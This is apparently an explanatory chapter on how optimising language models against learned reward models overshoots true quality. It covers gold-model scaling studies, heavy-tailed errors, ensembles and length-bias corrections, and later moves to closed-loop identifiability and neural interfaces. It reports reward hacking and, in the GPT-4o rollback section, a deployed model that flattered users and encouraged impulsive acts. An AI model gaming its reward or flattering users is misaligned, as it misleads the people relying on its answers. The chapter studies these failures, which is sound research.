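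Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it on thousands of such comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model to turn scores into probabilities:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities the same.

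The preferred answer about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which of these properties made the user prefer it. If good answers in the training data tend to be long, a reward model can predict most choices by giving some credit for length itself.

### Two ways to raise the score

In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it over thousands of steps. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being optimised the *policy*.

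Both methods move the policy away from its original behaviour, and KL divergence measures how far. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over all its answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a simple formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Choosing the better of two answers gives a KL of 0.19, and choosing the best of 150 gives about 4. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a *KL penalty* that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

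### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how the true quality of answers changes during optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which served as an audit measure because the optimisation never used it.

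The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at the start, and β how quickly that benefit declines. The table applies the best-of-n formula with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

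| d | KL | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Picking the best-scoring answer improves quality most when there are about 150 to choose from. With more, quality falls, and the best-scoring of 24 million answers is no better than one picked at random. Nobody would generate that many answers to a question, but reinforcement learning can easily move a policy as far from its starting point as choosing among them would.

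The reinforcement-learning formula falls more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at a KL of about 7 and disappears at about 55. KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, though, because reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that affect neither score, and so needs a larger KL to achieve the same result. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

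Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores began to fall later. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

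The proxy stays fixed during optimisation while the answers it scores change, and a given score comes to indicate lower quality than it did at the start. The training algorithm has found a shortcut, in the sense used earlier. The problem could be worse in practice than in the experiment, because the gold and proxy models shared an architecture and may have made some of the same mistakes, which people would not make.

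### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an output with a higher score is better, on average, by half the difference in score, so choosing higher-scoring outputs doesn't lower expected quality.

Gao and colleagues therefore mainly suspect a different cause, that reward models fail on answers unlike those in their training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the score may keep rising with length well after longer answers have stopped being better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation, that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answer the training data barely covered.

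Statistically, errors can cancel the gains from selection in two ways. One is through *heavy tails*, which make extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how best-of-n behaves as n grows, assuming that quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it.

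| Type of error | Average quality of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with somewhat fatter tails | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | Rises, then returns to that of a random answer |

Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward can eliminate the gain from selection, but they can't make the result worse than a random choice in the long run unless the errors are larger for worse answers.

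Suppose good and bad answers are equally common. Good answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while bad answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers scoring above 1, good ones outnumber bad ones by two to one. Among those scoring above 5, bad ones outnumber good ones by more than 13 to one, because their scores are more spread out. Selecting for high scores therefore favours good answers at first, but favours bad ones when the selection is very strong.

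Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough formula for the turning point when both sets of scores are normal:

n = e^(gap in averages² ÷ (2 × gap in standard deviations²))

In the example this is about 7. If the standard deviation of the bad answers were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be about 3,000. The formula is crude, since by direct calculation the two tails in the example cross at a score that one answer in 44 exceeds. But it shows that a small difference in spread can decide whether a sample of 100 is safe.

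A reward model can fail even if its scores are right on average at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a score that is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting only the highest-scoring answers produces middling quality.

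Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores, on strings the chat model would almost never have written. This suggests that heavy tails did not cause the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, leaving errors that depend on quality as the remaining explanation. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. A stronger search might have found heavy tails, and OpenAI's reward models might have had them even if these two did not.

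### How often real reward models fail

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a rise followed by a fall as one possibility, along with steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

Steady improvement seems to be common with moderate numbers of answers. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. Choosing answers by score led to a decline in only a few pairs, all of which involved writing code.

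They also generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never fell clearly as n grew when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. Withholding the question did not cause a clear decline on a set of easier problems.

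These results are reassuring about choosing among a few dozen answers, but they don't extend to stronger optimisation. A flaw confined to the top 0.01% of scores has almost no effect until the choice is among thousands of answers. Standard accuracy tests also miss such flaws, because they average over all answers. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, a reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet selecting heavily by its scores made the results worse.

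### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that, if quality is normally distributed, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and M is the number of comparisons. The remaining quantity, p, is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. It stands for how much the comparisons made on some prompts reveal about others.

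The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of all of these could do no better than pick the best, and the best of m normal draws is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should set K close to log(pM), because a smaller K would waste information and a larger one would risk over-optimising.

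Extra optimisation therefore requires much more data. In the best-of-n example above, the gold score peaked at a KL of 4, which under this rule corresponds to a pM of about 55. Moving the peak to a KL of 9 would require about 150 times as many comparisons. If α stayed at 1, the gain at the peak would rise only from 1 to 1.5.

The team tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score, then checked how that peak grew with M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly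 looser.

The 2022 and 2026 results agree that the gain at first grows with the square root of KL, but they differ on what happens later. In the 2026 theory, the proxy gives each answer's expected quality in light of the comparisons, so optimising it harder can't lower expected quality, and the gain levels off. The theory therefore explains the ceiling but not the decline beyond it, which the 2022 formulas still describe better. The main experiment tested how high the peak is, but not whether it occurs at a KL of log(pM). Even if it does, the rule would be hard to apply exactly, because developers can't easily measure p, which is a theoretical quantity.

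### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

A KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but its measured benefit is small. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its gold score was no better than an unpenalised policy's at the same KL. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty could fail completely. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a thousand replies would raise its average score by more than 10. Its KL would be only 0.02, about a tenth of the KL from choosing the better of two answers. The other 999 replies would be unchanged, so average quality would hardly move. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, although training might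 not find them.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They compared three ways of combining their scores, which an invented example illustrates.

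| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Answer B | 3.5 from all five | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

One faulty score is enough to make the average prefer answer A. The two cautious rules prefer answer B.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the team mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation with or without the mislabelling, but the simple average showed some with it.

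Over-optimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious ensemble rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and the final gold score was then much lower. Judged by gold score, ensembles are clearly better than a KL penalty alone, and the two work best together.

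*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less compute than running several reward models. It uses a single reward model with three separate output layers, and it reached a gold score similar to that of three full models. Neither version can detect an error that all the members share, which is a serious limit for the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, whose members all learned from the same comparisons.

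Developers can address the problem more directly by collecting new comparisons. After a round of optimisation, people compare answers from the new policy, and developers retrain the reward model on the kinds of answer it now has to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict a large benefit from this, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.4 and falls to zero at a distance of 7.4. Covering that distance in four rounds would yield a gain of about 5.1.

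Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this prediction over four rounds, using a gold model to label the new comparisons. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and the gold score rose. For most methods, however, the gains faded after the third round, whereas the prediction implies that every round of equal distance adds the same gain. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method the team tried.

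Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest comparisons. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model as the ensemble study, but different policies and measures, so their results don't show whether fresh comparisons work better than ensembles. Both studies also used small policies, with 0.4 and 1.4 billion parameters.

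### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often know about a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and try to remove it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can push the policy towards a different, correlated bias. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a widely used open reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the length of each answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

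| Average result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

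Without the penalty, training left both confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues point out that reward models tend to give higher scores to a confident tone, so cutting expressions of doubt both shortens an answer and raises its score. Shorter answers might also leave out reasoning that would have helped the model answer correctly.

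A correction can also overshoot. The team retested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Across all the answers in a test set, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original. The effects on quality were mixed. On one general test, results got worse for two reward models and better for two others. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

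Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers optimise a policy against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measure several biases in its answers. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they reviewed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Twelve found better answers after optimisation but did not check the other biases.

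One of the biases they recommend tracking is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophancy, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their training experiment.

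### The GPT-4o rollback

The gold-model experiments treat the gold model's judgement as the truth. Human judgement can itself be a flawed signal, because people sometimes prefer an answer that isn't good for them. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still pass this flaw on to the policy.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

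The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

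The checks before release failed partly because they relied on evidence similar to the model's training signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them, just as the propofol pump did well in trials that scored it by its own index. The model also did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

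OpenAI is candid about the decision, but its account is weak evidence about the cause. It calls the account an early assessment and gives no figures. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Without versions of the model that each omit one change, it is unknown how much user ratings contributed to the problem.

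The remedies tested with gold models would probably not have prevented the problem. Reward models trained on the same ratings would all tend to give flattery high scores, so an ensemble would not reveal the problem. Fresh ratings from the same users would repeat the error. A strong KL penalty might have limited the change, but it would also have limited the improvements.

The best warning came from outside the feedback loop, from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when they rest on testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

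## What data from inside the loop can and cannot identify

Collecting more of the same data doesn't always correct an error, as with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would fit only one value of it, given the stated assumptions. If two values fit equally well, a larger sample can't distinguish them, so someone has to change the experiment, add another measurement or make a further assumption.

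### Two accounts of the same readings

In the earlier dosing model, a drug reduced the severity of an illness (x = 10 − u) and also lowered the instrument's reading directly (y = x − u). A drug that is twice as effective and has no direct effect on the instrument would instead give x = 10 − 2u and y = x. In both models, y = 10 − 2u.

| Dose u | Reading y | Severity, first drug | Severity, second drug |
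|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

A controller aiming for a reading of 4 gives a dose of 3 in either case. The severity is then 7 with the first drug and 4 with the second, but the doses and readings are identical.

Randomising the dose doesn't help. If researchers assigned doses by lot to thousands of patients, they would find that each unit lowers the reading by 2. That is a sound estimate of the total effect, but the total is a sum:

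total effect on the reading = effect through the state + direct effect on the sensor

The 2 could be 1 + 1, as with the first drug; 2 + 0, as with the second; or 0 + 2, as with paracetamol, in which case the severity would still be 10. Calibrating the instrument on untreated patients doesn't settle which, because it shows only that y = x when the dose is zero. A change in the relation between x and y creates the same ambiguity. For example, PSA can halve because half the cancer cells have died or because each cell makes half as much.

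### When the dose follows the reading

Feedback creates a separate problem, which concerns only how the dose affects the reading. Let y be the reading's distance from its target and u the dose above or below its usual level, and suppose that

y(t+1) = a × y(t) + b × u(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that would remain at the next reading without any change in dose, and b is the effect of one unit of drug. If the controller always sets u = k × y, the equation becomes

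y(t+1) = (a + bk) × y(t) + noise

The record then determines only the sum a + bk. With k = 1, the sum is 0.4 if a = 0.9 and b = −0.5 (deviations fade slowly and the drug is strong), but also if a = 0.5 and b = −0.1 (deviations fade quickly and the drug is weak). If staff stopped adjusting the dose when the reading was 10 above target, the reading would still be about 5.9 above after five steps in the first case, but only about 0.3 above in the second. The record therefore can't show whether the adjustments are necessary.

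Changing the controller's setting resolves this. With k = 2, the sum is −0.1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves for an almost identical system that any two different settings give a unique answer. The other standard solution is to add a random amount v to each dose, so that u = k × y + v. Because v is independent of the patient's condition, the next reading changes by b on average for each unit of v.

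Data from a controller with one fixed setting are sometimes enough to identify the system. In *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975) derived exact conditions for this when the feedback is linear and noise-free and there is no outside signal. According to Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, the key condition is that the controller is complex enough relative to the system it controls. For example, suppose the controller responds to the previous reading instead of the latest one, so that u(t) = k × y(t−1). The next reading is then a × y(t) + bk × y(t−1) plus noise, and a regression on the last two readings gives a and b separately. But this assumes that an untreated patient's next reading depends only on the latest one. If it also depends on earlier readings, the ambiguity returns.

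Having only a few candidate models also helps. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* cites earlier work showing that, when the unknown parameters can take only a finite number of values, almost any fixed linear controller can distinguish them under mild conditions. In the example, the two pairs coincide only at k = 1. But a system that is identifiable in theory can still be impractical to identify. At a setting of 1.01, the sums would be 0.395 and 0.399, and distinguishing those would take roughly 200,000 readings.

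### Estimating the drug's effect despite feedback

The simplest analysis of closed-loop data can get even the direction of an effect wrong. If the controller sets the drug dose u to twice the reading y, then y = u/2, so a plot of readings against the doses they triggered rises by half a unit per unit of dose. The drug seems to raise the reading, but the plot only shows the controller's rule with the axes swapped.

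More careful methods can produce a similar error. Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems, Lecture 10* that feedback makes each dose depend on earlier noise in the readings, which biases the estimates from several methods that work well without feedback. Spectral analysis, which compares how the dose and the reading vary at each frequency, gives a mixture of the drug's effect and the controller's rule. More data reduces the random error in this estimate but doesn't remove the bias.

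By the 1970s, such failures had caused confusion about whether engineers could learn from closed-loop data at all. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) showed that they often can, by choosing the model that best predicts each reading from earlier doses and readings, as they would if there were no feedback. *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* (Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström, 1974) had already studied controllers that alternate between several feedback rules. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) later brought the main methods into a single framework.

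Engineers distinguish three approaches:

| Approach | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Predicts readings from past doses and readings | Enough variation in the data and a good model of the noise |
| Indirect | Measures how the whole loop responds to an outside signal, then subtracts the controller's part | A recorded outside signal and an exact description of the controller |
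| Joint | Measures how both dose and reading respond to an outside signal, then compares the responses | Usually a recorded outside signal |

The direct approach depends heavily on the noise model. In Enqvist's example, which uses 10,000 samples from a simple controlled system, a model with the right equation for the system gave a biased answer when its description of the noise was too simple and an accurate one when that description was correct. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) analyses this bias and how to choose a noise model that avoids it.

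The indirect approach can give a wrong answer if the controller is described incorrectly. Suppose a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, and the controller's manual gives k = 1, but a limit on the dose makes the controller behave more like k = 0.8. The loop's measured response is then 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. An analyst who trusts the manual will calculate a = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and conclude that untreated deviations never fade. An anaesthetist who sometimes overrides a pump could cause a similar error.

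The joint approach works without a description of the controller. If a random change in the target raises the dose by 2 units on average and lowers the next reading by 1, each unit of drug lowers the reading by 0.5. But the joint and indirect approaches usually give less precise estimates than a direct fit with a good noise model.

### The cost of probing

Sufficient variation is called *persistent excitation*, meaning that the inputs keep varying in enough independent ways to separate all the unknown parameters. In the loop with k = 1, the dose may vary widely, but it always equals the reading, so the two never vary independently.

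This requirement conflicts with the purpose of control. Pelckmans points out that good control often calls for limited inputs, while identification needs substantial ones. In the example with b = −0.5, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and researchers add random doses with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 400 readings, the standard error of b is about

1 ÷ (0.5 × √400) = 0.1

That is enough to distinguish −0.5 from −0.1. The random doses raise the variance of the reading by about 6% throughout the experiment. Doubling their size would cut the number of readings needed to 100 but quadruple the extra variance, so the total disturbance would be the same. Larger doses shorten the experiment but may push a patient outside the safe range.

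*Dual control* is the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works. The dose that looks best now may provide no new information, while a slightly worse one could provide information that improves every later decision. Early probing is therefore more valuable in a long treatment than in a short one. A controller that never probes may keep acting on a mistaken model because its doses never produce data that would reveal the mistake.

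Researchers can choose probes that limit how much they disturb the system. Forssell's thesis, *Closed-loop Identification*, derives the best combination of controller and outside signal when both the input and the output may vary only within limits. Gustavsson and colleagues note that the most informative input may require feedback, so switching the controller off isn't always the best way to learn. For systems with several inputs, *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* shows that researchers don't always need to probe every one.

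An engineer who knew a and b exactly could predict how any dose would change the reading, but couldn't separate the drug's effect on the patient from its effect on the instrument.

### Separating the state from the sensor

A second signal can provide the missing information if the intervention affects it only through the hidden state. In the dosing model, suppose another instrument reads the true severity, apart from random error. At a dose of 3, it reads 7 on average while the first instrument reads 4, so the drug's direct effect on the first instrument is −3. This inference assumes that the drug doesn't directly affect the second instrument, which the two readings alone can't prove. A movement sensor in a brain-stimulation implant probably meets this condition, since stimulation doesn't change how the sensor works. The competing anaesthesia monitors don't meet it, because paralysis lowered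 their readings too.

Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, use the same idea to correct official records. A county's reported disaster losses depend on both the damage and how the county collects its data, whereas physical sensors respond only to the damage. The method uses the sensors to find counties with similar damage, and then compares reports from places with and without reporting bias. In its simplest form, the model is

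reported loss = true loss + α × bias

where bias is 0 or 1 and α is the size of the error.

The proof treats the damage and the presence of bias as known, but in practice a neural network has to infer both, so the proof depends on the network inferring them correctly. A closed loop can also leave no similar patients to compare. If the controller gives every severely ill patient a large dose, none of them receives a small one.

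Time can also separate a drug's effect on an illness from its effect on the sensor. Suppose the drug has lowered a reading from 10 to 4. In the washout period, after the patient stops taking it, the reading rises to 6 within an hour and then takes a week to return to 10. If the sensor effect fades within the hour and the illness returns over the week, the sensor effect was 2 and the severity during treatment was 6. If the illness returns within the hour and the sensor effect fades over the week, the severity was 8. Researchers can therefore detect two processes from a washout, but they need outside knowledge to tell which is which. If both effects fade at the same rate, a washout can't separate them. The method also fails if stopping the drug causes a rebound that makes the patient temporarily worse than before treatment.

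Another option is to measure the sensor's behaviour in advance, while the hidden state is known or held constant. If bench tests show that an instrument reads one point too low per unit of drug, a reading of 4 at a dose of 3 means a severity of 7. This assumes that the same correction applies in patients, and it may not. In the paralysis experiments, BIS fell by roughly 25 points in awake volunteers, but paralysis has much less effect on it in well-anaesthetised patients. A pump that added 25 points for every paralysed patient could therefore turn a correct reading of 45 into 70 and give unnecessary propofol.

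### Two proxies for a hidden cause

*Proximal causal inference* addresses a related problem, in which an unrecorded condition affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare. It uses two imperfect proxies for that condition. Suppose doctors tend to give a drug to sicker patients, but nobody records exactly how sick they are. Before treatment, a nurse rates each patient's severity, and the doctor may use the rating. A laboratory test also measures severity, with some noise, but the doctor doesn't see the result. The numbers below are invented.

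| Treatment | Nurse's rating | Average test result | Average days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 2 | 4 |
| None | High | 4 | 8 |
| Drug | Low | 5 | 6 |
| Drug | High | 7 | 10 |

If the four groups are equally large, treated patients stay in hospital for 8 days on average and untreated patients for 6, so the drug looks harmful. But within each treatment, a test result 2 points higher goes with 4 more days. One formula fits all four rows:

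days = 2 × test result − 4 × drug

where drug is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The drug therefore shortens a stay by four days. This formula is a *bridge function*, which uses a measurable proxy in place of the hidden severity.

Comparing patients with the same test result would leave some bias. The test is noisy, so the patients doctors chose to treat are probably sicker than untreated patients with the same result. Grouping patients by treatment and the nurse's rating averages out the test's errors.

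*Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions this requires. In the example, the nurse's rating may affect the length of stay only through the treatment, and neither the treatment nor the rating may affect the test result. At every level of severity, patients must have some chance of receiving each treatment. The proxies must also carry enough information about severity, a condition called *completeness*. If patients with high and low ratings had the same average test result, the data would not determine the 2 in the formula. If their averages differed only slightly, small sampling errors would change the answer greatly.

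Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply these ideas to records of decisions made over time. Their method can estimate how well a policy based only on the recorded information would have performed, but not how the hidden condition changes the effect of each action, because the records don't determine that.

Proximal methods help with drift only if a suitable proxy exists. If the recorded outcome is a signal that the treatment disturbs, the method estimates the total effect on that signal, as a randomised trial would. Separating state from sensor would again require a measurement that the treatment doesn't affect. Two proxies with independent random errors aren't enough, because they would still agree if a drug biased both readings downward by 3.

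The same limit applies to Bo and Ghassami (2026), who use noisy measurements as proxies to learn how experts make decisions. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* shows that copying the experts' recorded choices can produce a systematic error when hospitals measure differently, and that more data does not remove it. They aim for a policy that doesn't depend on how the measurements are made. However, they assume that, for a given hidden state, the measurement is unrelated to the recorded conditions around it, which would generally fail if treatment affected both. They mainly address differences between settings, such as equipment calibration, rather than changes that the treatment causes.

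### When the user and the interface both adapt

A neural interface turns signals from nerves or muscles into commands for a device. In a *co-adaptive* interface, the user learns to control the device while the *decoder*, the software that translates the signals, adapts to the user. This makes it difficult to tell how much of an improvement comes from the user.

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, studied this with 14 people who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. The decoder converted signals from 64 electrodes into cursor velocity. It started with random settings and adjusted itself about every 20 seconds. For each 20-second window, Madduri used linear regression to estimate the user's *encoder*, the rule that turns what the user sees into muscle activity:

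muscle activity = encoder × task variables + constant

The eight task variables were the target's position and velocity and the cursor's position and velocity errors, each measured horizontally and vertically. The estimated encoders changed less from window to window as a trial went on, which Madduri took as a sign that users were settling on a strategy.

The team later published a theory of such interfaces in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), the theory lets researchers predict how changes to the algorithm will affect performance and shows how an interface can shape its user's behaviour.

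Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts that changing the decoder changes the behaviour of the whole system, but argues that the estimated encoders don't uniquely identify the user's behaviour. He proves this by constructing two different users who produce the same estimates. In a simplified version with one muscle and one task variable, the first user always responds with muscle activity equal to the error, a gain of 1. The second user has a gain of 1.5 in the first half of each window and 0.5 in the second half. If the errors are equally large in both halves, the regression gives a gain of 1 for both users.

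The construction depends on the second user changing strategy within the window. In general, if Δ is the difference between the two users' rules at a given moment and x is the list of task variables, the estimates match only if

sum over the window of Δ × x × xᵀ = 0

where x × xᵀ is the table of products of every pair of task variables. If Δ stays constant within the window, it can be taken outside the sum. It must then be zero unless some task variables always move together, leaving a direction in which the data contain no variation. Waggoner gives "finite samples or collinearity" as examples of when the construction works, but a finite sample isn't enough by itself. Madduri's windows had 1,200 samples for eight variables, which is plenty to determine a steady linear rule if the variables move independently and the noise is unrelated to them.

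The theorem is correct about the encoder estimates, but it doesn't support Waggoner's claim that the two systems are "observationally equivalent", because the raw recordings would differ and shorter windows could reveal the change from 1.5 to 0.5. The proof also shows only that a changing user can appear steady, while the greater worry about Madduri's interpretation is that a steady user could appear to change.

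The estimated encoder can change even when the user's rule stays the same, if that rule isn't linear. Suppose muscle activity equals the square of the error. A line fitted to the data at errors of 1 and 3 has a slope of 4, while a line fitted at errors of 1 and 2 has a slope of 3. The estimated slope therefore falls as the decoder improves and errors shrink. Noise that persists in the muscles could have a similar effect, because it moves the cursor and so becomes correlated with later errors, as in the feedback loops that Enqvist describes.

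Madduri's data do not rule out such effects. Muscle activity rebuilt from the estimated encoders reproduced the cursor's velocity with an average R-squared of 0.75, so a fixed linear rule captured much of the behaviour but not all. The fit was worse for 60-second windows, which could be because users were changing, but each of those windows also covered several versions of the decoder. Poor excitation is less of a concern, at least for the target's movements, because the target followed an unpredictable path made of several sine waves. Responses to errors may be harder to estimate late in a trial, when the errors are smaller.

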